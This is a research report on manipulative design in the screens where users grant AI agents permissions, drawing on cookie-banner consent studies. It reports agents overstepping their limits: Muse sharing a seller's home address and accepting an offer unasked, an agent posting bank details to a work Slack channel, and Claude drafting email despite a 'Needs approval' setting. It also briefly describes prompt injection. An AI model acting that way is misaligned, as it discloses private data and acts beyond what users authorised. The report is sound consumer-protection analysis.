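# Manipulative design in the screens that grant autonomy to AI agents, and how regulators could respond

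## What a user grants when an AI agent is allowed to act

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as sending mail, buying goods or running commands. A chatbot only gives answers, so it can help word an email, but an agent can receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply by itself (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Agents went from a hobby to a product category in under a year (Heaton, 2026, *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*). Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched one called Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in Britain in November. OpenAI sells a rival line called dots.

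*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight booking to explain how an agent works. The agent consists of a language model, a memory that holds facts about the user, and tools that connect it to outside services. When the user asks for a flight, the agent picks a travel reservation tool, fetches the user's name and date of birth from memory, searches for flights, supplies the card details and makes the booking. Some agents stop to ask the user for the card number, while others complete the booking without asking.

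An agent's permissions are what the user has allowed it to see or do. Each permission has a scope, meaning the limits on which data and actions it covers, how much money the agent can spend, and how long the permission lasts. The user sets the scope by answering questions on screens. The company that offers the agent (the agent vendor) usually designs those screens, and it has a stake in the user's answers.

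### Three moments of granting

The user's first decision comes at set-up, when they pick a permission mode, which determines the actions the agent can take without asking. The legal essay *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) sorts delegation into four levels. At the lowest level, the agent fills a shopping cart or writes a draft, and nothing happens until the user approves. At the second, it handles routine, low-stakes jobs such as renewing a subscription, within a spending cap or a list of approved services. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs in the user's name. At the fourth, it runs a whole chain of tasks, from comparing offers to paying and forwarding the invoice. Products don't have to follow this scheme, but it shows how much a user could delegate with one choice at set-up.

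Next the user connects accounts. An agent that tidies an inbox needs access to it, and the user grants this kind of access to an account or service on a screen called a consent page. In the usual workplace case Heaton describes, an employee clicks Allow to let a new app read mail, see the calendar and open files, just as they would to connect a mileage tracker. The click normally creates a standing grant, a permission that covers future actions without a new request, because the account provider issues the agent a reusable key.

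The user makes the remaining decisions while the agent works, through permission prompts that each cover one action. According to Fast Company Middle East, Muse checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that when Muse proposes an action, a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

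At set-up and on the consent page, the user decides early and knows little. Smartphones once relied on permissions that people granted when they installed an app, and Wu and colleagues point out that this works only if everyone knows in advance what the app will need. An agent often finds out what it needs halfway through a task. A prompt comes at a better time, since the user can see the actual recipient or price, but an agent may need many pieces of data for one request where a phone app needs a handful. People who must answer many prompts stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. If the prompt offers an "always allow" button, a tired user can grant standing permission with one click when asked about a single action.

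### From "read my mail" to "buy things until I say stop"

Suppose an assistant can manage a user's mail, calendar and shopping, but the user grants it only "read my mail". The assistant can find a school's message about a trip, report the date and summarise the week. It needs further permission to reply to the school or add the date to the calendar. The user still risks having private mail exposed, which is serious enough because the mailbox also holds messages from friends and family who never agreed to let the assistant read them.

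Permission to "send mail and buy things until I say stop" is a much larger grant, though it takes no longer to click. It lets the assistant write to other people in the user's name and spend the user's money, with no end date. A mistake in a summary stays on the user's screen, where the user may catch it, but if the assistant accepts an offer by mistake, the other party sees the acceptance first.

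Vendors can keep these powers separate, even in a mass-market product. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) lists three separate permissions in one shopping task: connecting a retailer, letting the agent read the inbox and authorising a purchase. Meta says that each purchase needs its own approval, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method, and that a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. One payment route uses a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Bell's *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (2026) describes an even narrower arrangement, in which the user gives the agent specific messages and keeps the rest of the inbox closed to it.

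Users may not understand the scope they have chosen. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let the AI agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. Robb later learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, where he had stored a pickup address. He had assumed that the agent would check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer.

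Permissions can also combine in ways that no single screen shows. Heaton retells the case of Shane Mac, a software executive who gave an agent read-only access to his personal bank accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings and largest expenses to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack. Mac had connected the work Slack to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. The bank connection was read-only, as described, but the agent could still publish what it read there through another connection.

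Revoking a permission stops the agent from using it again, but doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

### What the vendor stands to gain

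Vendors have good commercial reasons to want broad grants. The most respectable is that agents work better the more they know. Joe Sullivan, once Facebook's chief security officer, says in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes an agent productive can also endanger its user. An agent that can reach the mail, the calendar and the shops gets more done, so its user will probably use it more and pay for it longer. Broad grants also reduce the number of permission prompts, each of which interrupts the user. Wu and colleagues call constant requests for permission incompatible with the automation agents are supposed to provide, and a vendor whose agent asks twice as often as its rival's will look worse in any quick comparison.

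Data gives vendors another motive to seek broad access. Axios reports that Meta can by default use the queries people send to its models, although users can turn this off. An agent with wider access has more to ask a model about, so a broad grant can give the vendor more data as well as being more convenient for the user.

Other interests favour narrow grants, and liability may be the strongest. On Rida's reading of European law, the business that designed the onboarding is the first to be held responsible if a pushy interface tainted the user's consent. If the agent exceeds clear instructions, its act does not bind the user, and the claim shifts towards the provider of the tool. A vendor that can show a specific, recent approval for a purchase is in a much better position than one that can show only a box ticked months earlier.

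Reputation matters too, particularly for a company with Meta's history. The National (2026) notes that Meta is selling Muse on safety and privacy, which critics have faulted in its earlier products. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg's promise that users choose which apps the agent can reach and "can disconnect them at any time." Robb's posts about the midnight buyer spread widely, Meta contacted him, and he disconnected Muse from most of his apps. If a vendor overreaches, the platform's owner may also restrict its agent's access. Apple has announced new controls for its Mac operating system because agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding.

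Granting an agent access also creates a security risk, because language models are open to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or tool that the agent reads. An attacker who takes control of an agent with unrestrained access gains all of that access, so Wu and colleagues appeal to the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the powers its current task requires. Muse follows this principle in part. Meta says the agent cannot see passwords or payment details and draws on a secure store instead, according to Fast Company Middle East.

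These business motives do not prove that any particular vendor has rigged a screen. But they explain why one company may offer both careful, separate permissions and an easy "always allow" in the same product, since its security and growth teams want different screens.

### Dark patterns, and a test for them

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if the options were presented fairly. Harry Brignull, the designer who coined the term, wrote in 2013 of interfaces "carefully crafted to trick users", which suggests the deception is deliberate. Later definitions don't require intent. A set of definitions published by ACM (2023), the Dutch consumer authority, includes a Californian statute under which a design's effect matters "regardless of a business's intent". *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Teixeira Santos and colleagues, 2024)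 takes the same position. This makes regulators' work easier, because they can inspect a screen but not its designer's state of mind.

Gray and colleagues merged ten earlier catalogues, from scholars, regulators and Brignull, into five families containing about sixty more specific patterns. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be so that people give up, as when a subscription that starts with one click can only be cancelled by phone. Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would have changed the user's mind. For example, a shop might slip a warranty into the basket. Interface interference uses layout to favour one answer over another, as in a pop-up with a large coloured "Yes" and a small grey "No thanks".

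Forced action makes people do something extra before they can get what they came for. A mild example is a shop that requires an account to buy a pair of socks. Social engineering exploits people's wish to follow others or their fear of missing out, for instance with a false notice that only two rooms are left at this price.

This report is about the screen on which a person decides what an agent may do. Websites can also use manipulative designs on the agents themselves, which is a different problem. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* that six agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that human supervision helped but added mental load.

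Vendors are entitled to recommend their products, so a regulator needs to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A workable test is whether users would make the same choice if the screen gave the options equal prominence, effort and information. Suppose a mail assistant offers "read and send" beside "read only". The vendor may say, if it is true, that the assistant saves more time when it can send. If both buttons are the same size, take one click and state what the agent will be able to do, a user who picks "read and send" has been persuaded. If "read only" sits behind a grey link and three further pages, many of the people who accept the broad grant may have done so only because it was quicker.

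The test has the advantage of being feasible. A researcher can show the vendor's screen to one random group and the equalised screen to another, then compare how many people choose the broad grant. If 70 in 100 accept on the first screen and 45 in 100 on the second (invented figures), the vendor's design accounts for a net 25 acceptances per 100 people. Researchers have tested cookie banners in much the same way.

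Treating options equally still takes judgement, because one has to come first in the list and something has to happen when the user skips the question. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) offers a complementary method, which compares a design with the standard version of the same function. The design is dark if it lacks something the standard includes and the difference benefits the owner and harms the user. This works well for an online shopping basket, which everybody understands, but agent permission screens are so new that they hardly have a standard version.

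Users can make poor choices even when a screen is fair. Wu and colleagues gave 205 participants data-sharing scenarios and found that people commonly granted too much or too little permission. Robb's surprise alone does not show that Meta manipulated him. To judge that, we would need to know what the screen told him about addresses and offers when he clicked "always allow", and how hard it would have been to choose a narrower permission.

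## How much design changes consent: evidence from cookie banners

Researchers have been running this kind of comparison on cookie banners since 2018. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use cookies to recognise the same person across sites. European law requires the visitor's consent for any cookie that the site doesn't strictly need. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Websites responded with banners, and by mid-2018 about 62% of popular EU sites showed one (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019, *(Un)informed Consent*).

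Cookie banners are useful for studying consent because nearly everyone online sees them, the answer is usually yes or no, and software can log the click. The company showing the banner also profits from a yes, much as an agent vendor can profit from a broad grant of autonomy. Researchers published the main experiments between 2019 and 2021, so the effect sizes are several years old. Recent studies mostly count how often sites use each design.

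### Hiding the refuse button

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) used software to visit the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom in September 2019. It recorded the consent banners on 680 of them, all from five large suppliers of ready-made banners. The researchers checked three conditions drawn from European law: the visitor consents by a clear act such as a click, refusing everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box starts out ticked. Only 11.8% of the 680 sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% had one that visitors could reach in as few clicks as "accept all". The 11.8% is an upper limit on the share of sites that complied with the law, because the software did not assess colours, button sizes or the quality of the explanations.

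To find out whether a missing "reject all" button matters, the same team recruited 40 people in the United States and had them install a browser extension. As the participants browsed as usual, the extension added a consent pop-up to about every fourth page. Each person saw each of eight designs four times, which produced 1,280 responses. Some pop-ups had "accept all" and "reject all" side by side. Others had only "accept all", and anyone who wanted to refuse had to click "more options" first.

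Moving the option to refuse off the pop-up's first page raised consent by 22 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the website and by 23 when it was a banner across the screen. The 95% confidence interval for the blocking version runs from 15 to 29 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. Blocking the website made no measurable difference to the answers people gave, but they ignored the banner more than three times as often as the blocking pop-up.

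This seems to be because people rarely look past the first page, where 93% of all interactions ended. When Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their own answers, 25 said that the answers didn't fully match their ideal settings, and the reason they gave most often was the design of the pop-ups. Some felt that a pop-up had forced them to accept even though they could have refused on the next page, which comes close to the definition of a dark pattern.

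Putting more detail on the first page lowered acceptance. A list of the purposes for collecting data lowered it by about 9 points, a list of the companies that would receive the data by 20, and both lists together by 12. It is odd that both lists had less effect than the list of companies alone, but with 40 participants the ranking means little. People hardly used the controls that came with the lists, and consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of the 1,280 responses. Seeing the list probably put people off more than the extra control helped them. A list of well-known companies might have had a weaker effect, because the researchers had deliberately included unfamiliar foreign companies and strings of gibberish, all copied from real websites.

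### Boxes that start out ticked

Utz and colleagues ran a much larger field experiment with a German shopping website. From late November 2018 to mid-March 2019, they showed each of 82,890 visitors one of several versions of the site's cookie banner. The visitors had come to read about products and did not know at first they were in a study.

Some versions listed the uses of cookies, such as analytics, social media and marketing, with a checkbox for each. Others listed the outside companies. Around 30% of visitors on phones and tablets and 10% of those on computers accepted everything when the boxes were ticked by default, compared with fewer than one visitor in a thousand when the boxes were empty.

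Nouwens and colleagues, among others, repeat a more dramatic version of this result, in which ticking the boxes in advance raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%. Both percentages are correct for the banner that listed uses, but they leave out everyone who ignored it. About 4,000 people saw each version, and only 1,380 submitted a choice when the boxes were ticked and 1,239 when they were empty. The 0.16% represents two people. Among everyone who saw the banner, the difference is a little under 30 percentage points. That is still very large, and it is the better number for a regulator because a person who ignores a banner has not consented.

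One German shop could be unusual, so Utz and colleagues compared their figures with records from Cookiebot, a banner supplier, covering about three million decisions on 2,000 websites. Among people who made a choice, 5.6% accepted all cookies when the boxes were empty at the start and 98.8% when they were already ticked. This matches the pattern at the German shop, although it was not an experiment because each website had picked its own settings.

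A site can record consent through pre-ticked boxes without persuading anyone. Most visitors wanted to get rid of the banner, and the button that removed it also submitted the choices the site had already filled in. About 85% of the shop's visitors normally left within ten seconds, and those who dealt with a banner full of checkboxes typically took seven or eight seconds to do so. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked said they did it because the banner annoyed them, and 16 thought the site wouldn't work otherwise.

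### When people agree to everything

Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, found no such effect in their first experiment. They paid 228 people in the United Kingdom to give their first impressions of eight fake news websites, each of which opened with a consent request. The researchers varied whether "Agree" was preselected, whether it was blue, and whether refusing required clicking "Manage options" first. Each site used a different combination of these features, and one had none of them.

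Participants agreed 93.8% of the time, and only 4% ever changed their answer between sites. None of the three features had a clear effect.

The features may still be harmful. If 94% of people agree anyway, a manipulative design can sway few others, so an experiment can't measure its effect precisely. The estimates were extremely imprecise. Hiding the refusal option multiplied the odds of agreeing by an estimated 2.5, but the plausible range ran from halving the odds to multiplying them by 18.

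The researchers then reversed the design for 255 new participants. "Do Not Agree" could now be selected in advance or coloured blue, and "Agree" could be hidden behind "Manage options". Agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36% of participants changed their answer between sites. Selecting the refusal in advance doubled the odds of refusing, and hiding "Agree" multiplied them by about two and a half. Either change would raise the chance of refusing from 50% to roughly 70% for a person otherwise equally likely to agree or refuse. The blue button again made no clear difference.

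Graßl and colleagues suspect that habit explains the contrast. After years of banners on which "agree" was the quickest or only way to reach the page, people may agree automatically, even when the request is fair. Most participants in the first experiment agreed even on the site with no manipulative features. If so, manipulative designs added little because most participants were already in the habit of agreeing.

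Participants' memory of their choices fits this explanation. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, they incorrectly recalled 2.6% of their decisions in the first experiment and 15.3% in the second. Some had probably clicked through as usual without noticing that they had refused.

The 53% figure is also not reliable evidence of what people really wanted, because participants in both experiments said they had thought very little about their answers. The reversed designs exploited the same inattention to produce a more private result. Asking people whether they feel in control doesn't help much either, because in both experiments participants felt slightly more in control when an option was hidden behind "Manage options".

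The participants' backgrounds may explain why hiding the option to refuse mattered so much to Nouwens's 40 Americans and so little to Graßl's first group. The Americans had seen fewer European-style banners, and the researchers had told them to answer according to their preferences. They accepted everything 55% of the time and rejected everything 34% of the time, so design could still sway many of their choices. Graßl's participants lived in a country where banners are common and thought they were judging web design. If habit is the reason, design should matter most for requests that people haven't learned to click away, such as permission screens for agents, which are still new to most people.

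### Colour, position and wording

The evidence on colour is mixed. Utz and colleagues tested a banner that offered only "Accept", either as a coloured button or as a plain text link. The coloured button raised acceptance from 39% to 51% on mobile devices and from 21% to 27% on computers. But visitors could only accept or ignore this banner, not refuse, so the result may show only that people notice a button more easily than a link. In Graßl's experiments, where people had to choose between two answers, colour made no clear difference. A regulator who wants to challenge a grey "No thanks" beside a bright "Yes" would be wise to test that particular screen.

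A banner's position strongly affects whether people respond. On the German site, 37% of visitors interacted with a box in the lower left corner, compared with 3% for a bar along the top. A box over the text gets in the reader's way, while a bar at the top usually covers only the logo. These rates are weak evidence of which answer people give once they respond.

Wording had almost no effect in the same study, but the test was too weak to show that wording doesn't matter. Utz and colleagues compared "uses cookies" with "collects your data", each with and without a link to the privacy policy. All four versions had empty checkboxes, and almost nobody accepts everything on such a banner.

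### When the choice costs money

Clicking on a cookie banner has no obvious price, but Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, studied a decision that appeared to cost money. They surveyed a large sample of American adults, weighted to match the census, and then told them they had been signed up for a paid identity-theft protection service. One group could accept or decline on a simple screen. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" label on the accept button, and a third had to get through several more screens before they could decline.

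About 11% of the first group kept the service, compared with 26% of the second and 42% of the third. The aggressive version also made people angry. The mild version more than doubled sign-ups without doing so, so it may be the better choice for a company. Less educated participants were more vulnerable to the mild version than well-educated ones.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques one at a time. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, and messages urging people to act now had no effect. The result for obstruction agrees with Nouwens's finding that more people consented when the refuse button was removed from the first page.

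The first of these experiments combined several techniques, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The subscription was also invented, and an unexpected enrolment in the middle of a survey is unusual. Graßl and colleagues doubt that the result carries over easily to other settings. Still, only 11% of people wanted the service when the choice was simple, so habit can't have hidden the effect as it may have with cookies.

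### How common these designs are now

Manipulative design was common in early samples of cookie banners. Utz and colleagues looked at 1,000 banners from August 2018 and found that 57% steered visitors towards accepting. In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) examined the consent notices of 300 news outlets by hand in July 2019 and found dark patterns in every one. When they checked again in April 2020, three of the notices had none.

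*When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) reports the largest recent count of manipulative designs in cookie banners. Its software, UMBRA, checked 14,000 websites drawn from the European Union, the United States and the most popular sites worldwide. UMBRA looks for ten manipulative patterns known from earlier research and nine newer ones. It also clicks through each banner and compares the cookies the site sets when the page loads and after a visitor accepts, refuses or closes the banner. It was 99% accurate on a set of hand-labelled websites.

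Singh and colleagues found the newer patterns throughout their sample. Many sites set cookies before the visitor had answered or after the visitor had refused, and many made it hard to withdraw consent. Sites that obstructed withdrawal set 25% more cookies on average. Some publishers now charge visitors to refuse cookies, and one German site asked for €4.

Cookie banners are also hard to read. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the banner texts of 200 websites and found that they required a college graduate's reading level. Plain-language descriptions lowered this to a seventh-grader's level, but could not restore information that the websites had left out. The paper also cites an earlier survey of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86% of the sites that offered a "reject" option used visual tricks to encourage acceptance.

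Estimates of how common dark patterns are depend heavily on what researchers count. UMBRA flags a banner that doesn't explain in plain language what a cookie is, although its developers admit that the law doesn't explicitly require this in every case. It also flags any notice that covers more than 60% of the window, but in Nouwens's small experiment, blocking the page didn't change people's answers. A site could therefore have several of the listed patterns and still get much the same answers as a fair one. The studies also can't be used to infer a trend from 2019 to 2026, because Nouwens and colleagues applied three tests to British sites while Singh and colleagues applied nineteen to a much wider sample.

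### What each method can show

A crawl, in which software visits thousands of websites and records their banners, can show how common a design is and who uses it, but not how it affects people. In slides for California's privacy agency, also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) wrote that the prevalence of dark patterns implies that they work but doesn't prove it. A website may have copied its competitors or kept its supplier's default settings.

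Crawlers also miss things. Nouwens's software could detect whether a box was ticked but not whether the site respected that choice. People who inspect banners by hand notice more. Soe and colleagues, for example, found a Norwegian broadcaster that pleaded with visitors to reconsider after they had refused. But manual inspection is slow, and the results depend on the reviewers' judgement.

Field experiments come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, because they record what people do when they are busy with something else. But they need a website owner to agree, and the owner sets conditions. The German shop would not let Utz and colleagues block its pages, so they couldn't test a banner in the middle of the screen. Click records also don't show why people clicked or whether they regretted it.

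Online experiments give researchers more control. Graßl and colleagues could test every combination of three features and then question the participants about their choices. But the setting was artificial. Each fake news site stayed on the screen for three seconds, the participants had no reason to care about its cookies, and they were paid for finishing a task. These conditions could exaggerate a design's effect by making participants more careless than usual, but could equally hide it by making them agree to everything. Luguri and Strahilevitz found large effects on a choice that seemed to cost money, which suggests that low stakes don't fully explain the effects of design.

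Small samples also limit the evidence. Nouwens's 1,280 responses came from only 40 people, so they provide less evidence than responses from 1,280 different people would. Most of the 40 were young and university-educated. The researchers had already dropped eight participants who said the study had affected their answers, including some who accepted everything to supply more data. They argue that the general public might be easier to steer because their participants were better equipped than most to understand the pop-ups. That is plausible, but a sample of 40 similar people cannot confirm it.

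Surveys are a poor guide to how people use cookie banners. Bećirović and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 33% said they customised their cookie choices, and a 2023 study of actual behaviour in which 0.4% of users opened the detailed settings. The two studies covered different people, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The grades in the table below reflect how many people took part, how realistic their choice was, and whether other studies had similar results.

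| Design feature | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes or answers selected in advance | Accepting everything rose from under 0.1% to about 30% on mobile devices and 10% on computers (Utz and colleagues). Selecting the refusal doubled the odds of refusing (Graßl and colleagues). | Strong. A large field experiment, with similar results elsewhere. |
| Refusal moved off the first page | Consent rose by 22 to 23 points (Nouwens and colleagues). No clear effect where 94% agreed anyway, but hiding "Agree" raised the odds of refusing about 2.5 times (Graßl and colleagues). | Good on direction, weaker on size. The 22 to 23 points come from 40 people. |
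| Several dark patterns combined on a paid offer | Acceptance rose from about 11% to 26% with mild patterns and 42% with aggressive ones (Luguri and Strahilevitz). | Good for the combination. It does not isolate each technique, and the service was invented. |
| Purposes or companies listed on the first page | Consent fell by 9 to 20 points (Nouwens and colleagues). | Limited. One study of 40 people. |
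| Accept button in a bright colour | Acceptance rose by 12 points on mobile devices and 6 on computers when visitors could not refuse (Utz and colleagues). No clear effect when they could (Graßl and colleagues). | Mixed. |
| Barrier instead of banner | No measurable change in the answers, but people ignored the banner more often (Nouwens and colleagues). | Limited. One study of 40 people. |
| Position on the screen | 37% of visitors responded to a box at the lower left and 3% to a bar at the top (Utz and colleagues). | Good on whether people respond, but from one website. Weak on which answer they give. |
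| Wording and a privacy policy link | Very small differences (Utz and colleagues). | Weak. Almost nobody accepted everything in any version. |

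## Which nudges to expect in agent permission screens

The dark patterns of cookie banners and online shops suggest eight designs to look for when a vendor asks for permission on an agent's behalf. The evidence that agents already use them is patchy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial products in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, its browser-operating agent mode and its coding agent Codex. Vendors' help pages fill some of the gaps. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, lists 37 patterns with examples. It covers chatbots and the data they collect, so its examples show that a design exists, but not that a vendor has used it to win more autonomy for an agent.

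In the table, "documented" means that a named product has the feature. It doesn't mean that the vendor intended to manipulate anyone or that the feature would fail the test of equal prominence, effort and information.

| Pattern | Family | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broad mode selected in advance | Interface interference | Documented in Claude Code |
| "Allow all" beside a hidden "customise" | Obstruction and interface interference | Prediction. A ChatGPT pop-up on another subject has similar buttons |
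| Bundled scopes | Forced action, or sneaking if the label conceals part of the grant | Documented in Codex; a misleading label documented in Claude |
| Repeated requests after a refusal | Forced action | Prediction |
| Labels that make caution sound like a fault | Social engineering | Prediction |
| Features withheld until the user grants access | Forced action | Prediction for agents. Reported for ChatGPT's chat history |
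| Prompts so frequent that a standing grant brings relief | Forced action | Documented in ChatGPT, without evidence of intent |
| An agent that argues for more access | Social engineering | Prediction. Chatbots that ask for more data are documented |

### A broad mode selected in advance

The set-up screen lists several permission modes, with a broad one preselected, above a "Continue" button. Most people keep the default, partly because changing it takes thought and partly because it looks like a recommendation. An inspector can find this pattern in a minute by opening a new account and noting which mode is preselected.

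The clearest documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A mode that lets a model decide on approvals is now the default on three plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. ChatGPT's agent mode gave users even less to decide. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, where the agent could open Gmail without the approval that ChatGPT needed in an ordinary chat.

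### "Allow all" beside a hidden "customise"

In this design, a large button grants every permission, and a small link leads to a page of switches. Granting fewer permissions takes extra clicks and some reading, and the user can't tell in advance how much. This is the agent version of the cookie banner without a "reject all" button. Regulators can detect this design by counting the clicks each choice takes and comparing the size and contrast of the buttons.

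This is still a prediction for permission screens, but Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT pop-up with the same visual imbalance. The pop-up appears after a long conversation and suggests a break. "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to stop is a line of small text that reads "This was helpful".

ChatGPT's approval card presents the choice more fairly. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, it can offer "Deny", "Allow once", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow". Choosing "Always allow" takes one click, but to narrow it later the user must open the settings, find the app, sometimes open a separate menu for the account, pick another option and save. Even after that, the app stays connected until the user disconnects it.

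### Bundled scopes

A bundled request combines several permissions in a single choice. "Let the assistant manage your email" might cover reading, sending and deleting, so a person who only wants a summary of the inbox must also let the agent send and delete messages. The test for bundling is whether the user can grant one permission without the others.

Codex uses this kind of bundling. Its users can have a second AI model review the agent's requests in their place. This is off by default, but once turned on, it applies to every tool in the session. Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found coarse permissions and deceptive or missing options for revoking them. Finer permissions are technically possible, since Meta's Muse has separate ones for reading and sending mail.

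A setting can also give an agent more access than its label implies. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission ("Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval"). With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A user who picks "Needs approval" expects to be asked, even if an unsent draft does little harm and the inference may have been reasonable. The researchers found no reliable way to make Claude ask, short of cutting off the tool.

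Claude Cowork hid how long a permission lasted. Users who had let it read or delete files in a folder couldn't revoke that permission inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and kept it. Inspectors can catch both problems by choosing the narrowest setting, or revoking a permission, and then asking the agent to do something that should now be blocked.

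### Repeated requests after a refusal

Suppose a user declines calendar access on Monday, and on Wednesday the same request returns with the buttons "Allow" and "Not now". Asking again costs the vendor almost nothing, and a tired user only has to accept once. If each person had a 10% chance of accepting each request (a made-up figure for illustration) and the requests were independent, 65% of people would have accepted after ten requests. The pattern would be visible in a log of when the request returns after a no, compared with how often the agent checks back after a yes.

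This is a prediction, though ChatGPT's approval card already offers lasting approvals but no lasting refusal. Among the controls OpenAI lists for the card, "Always allow" and "Allow low-risk actions" stay in effect, while "Deny" stops only the action in question. Vendors can offer a lasting refusal, as Claude does with its "Blocked" setting.

Agents could also repeat a request in a new form. An agent denied permission to run one command can propose another with the same result, and the user is asked again. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Evidence of pestering would be that the user has no way to rule out the goal, or has ruled it out and is still asked. A second request alone isn't proof, because the agent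 may only be trying to finish its task.

### Labels that make caution sound like a fault

A vendor could call its modes "Full power" and "Limited", or label the refusal "No, I'll do everything myself". Such wording turns a decision about risk into a judgement of the user's competence. A researcher can test whether the labels affect people's choices by replacing them with plain descriptions of what the agent is allowed to do.

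None of the products described here is a clear example, so this is a prediction. GitHub (2026) calls the permission modes of its coding assistant Copilot "manual", "assisted" and "allow-all". "Manual" and "assisted" are both fair descriptions, though "assisted" sounds more pleasant, and "allow-all" makes clear what the user gives up.

### Features withheld until the user grants access

An agent may require access to a person's contacts before it will summarise their appointments for the week. By then the person has spent ten minutes on set-up and wants a result. Such demands are often legitimate, because an agent can't send mail without access to a mail account. To identify the demands that aren't, an inspector should refuse each permission in turn, list the features that stop working and check whether each one actually uses the permission.

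In the nearest reported case, cited by Joshi and colleagues, a researcher turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the chat history. An agent vendor could similarly tie the agent's memory of past tasks to the broad permission mode, so that anyone who narrows the agent's permissions has to start again.

### Prompts so frequent that a standing grant brings relief

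In this pattern, the user sees a prompt every few seconds, and each has a button that stops the prompts permanently. No single prompt is unfair. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agents and found that at least 14 ask for approval while they work, so the conditions for this pattern are common.

There is good evidence that people grant broad permissions to escape prompts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts that were hard to judge, such as one that shows a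 short command but not the script it will run, played a part in 31 reports. Some reports fall into both groups.

ChatGPT's desktop app is a documented example of the frequent prompts. On its default setting, it asked before it wrote files, edited them or opened apps, "to an almost irritating level", according to TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* That may just be caution. OpenAI itself complains on its alignment blog of the "large productivity costs" of agents that stop every few minutes for authorisation.

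A standing grant, which lets an agent act without asking each time, would suggest steering if it were much broader than the action that triggered the prompt. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation at every small update to a project list in Notion, a note-taking service. The user wanted to approve only that kind of action, selected pages, or the next 30 minutes. OpenAI has since documented standing grants that Michael and Roesner did not find in ChatGPT in the early summer, but the options on its help page cover low-risk actions or all supported actions for a whole account, and none is limited to one page or half an hour. An inspector can count the prompts in a typical task, work out what share users refuse, and compare the action behind each prompt with the standing grant offered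 beside it.

### An agent that argues for more access

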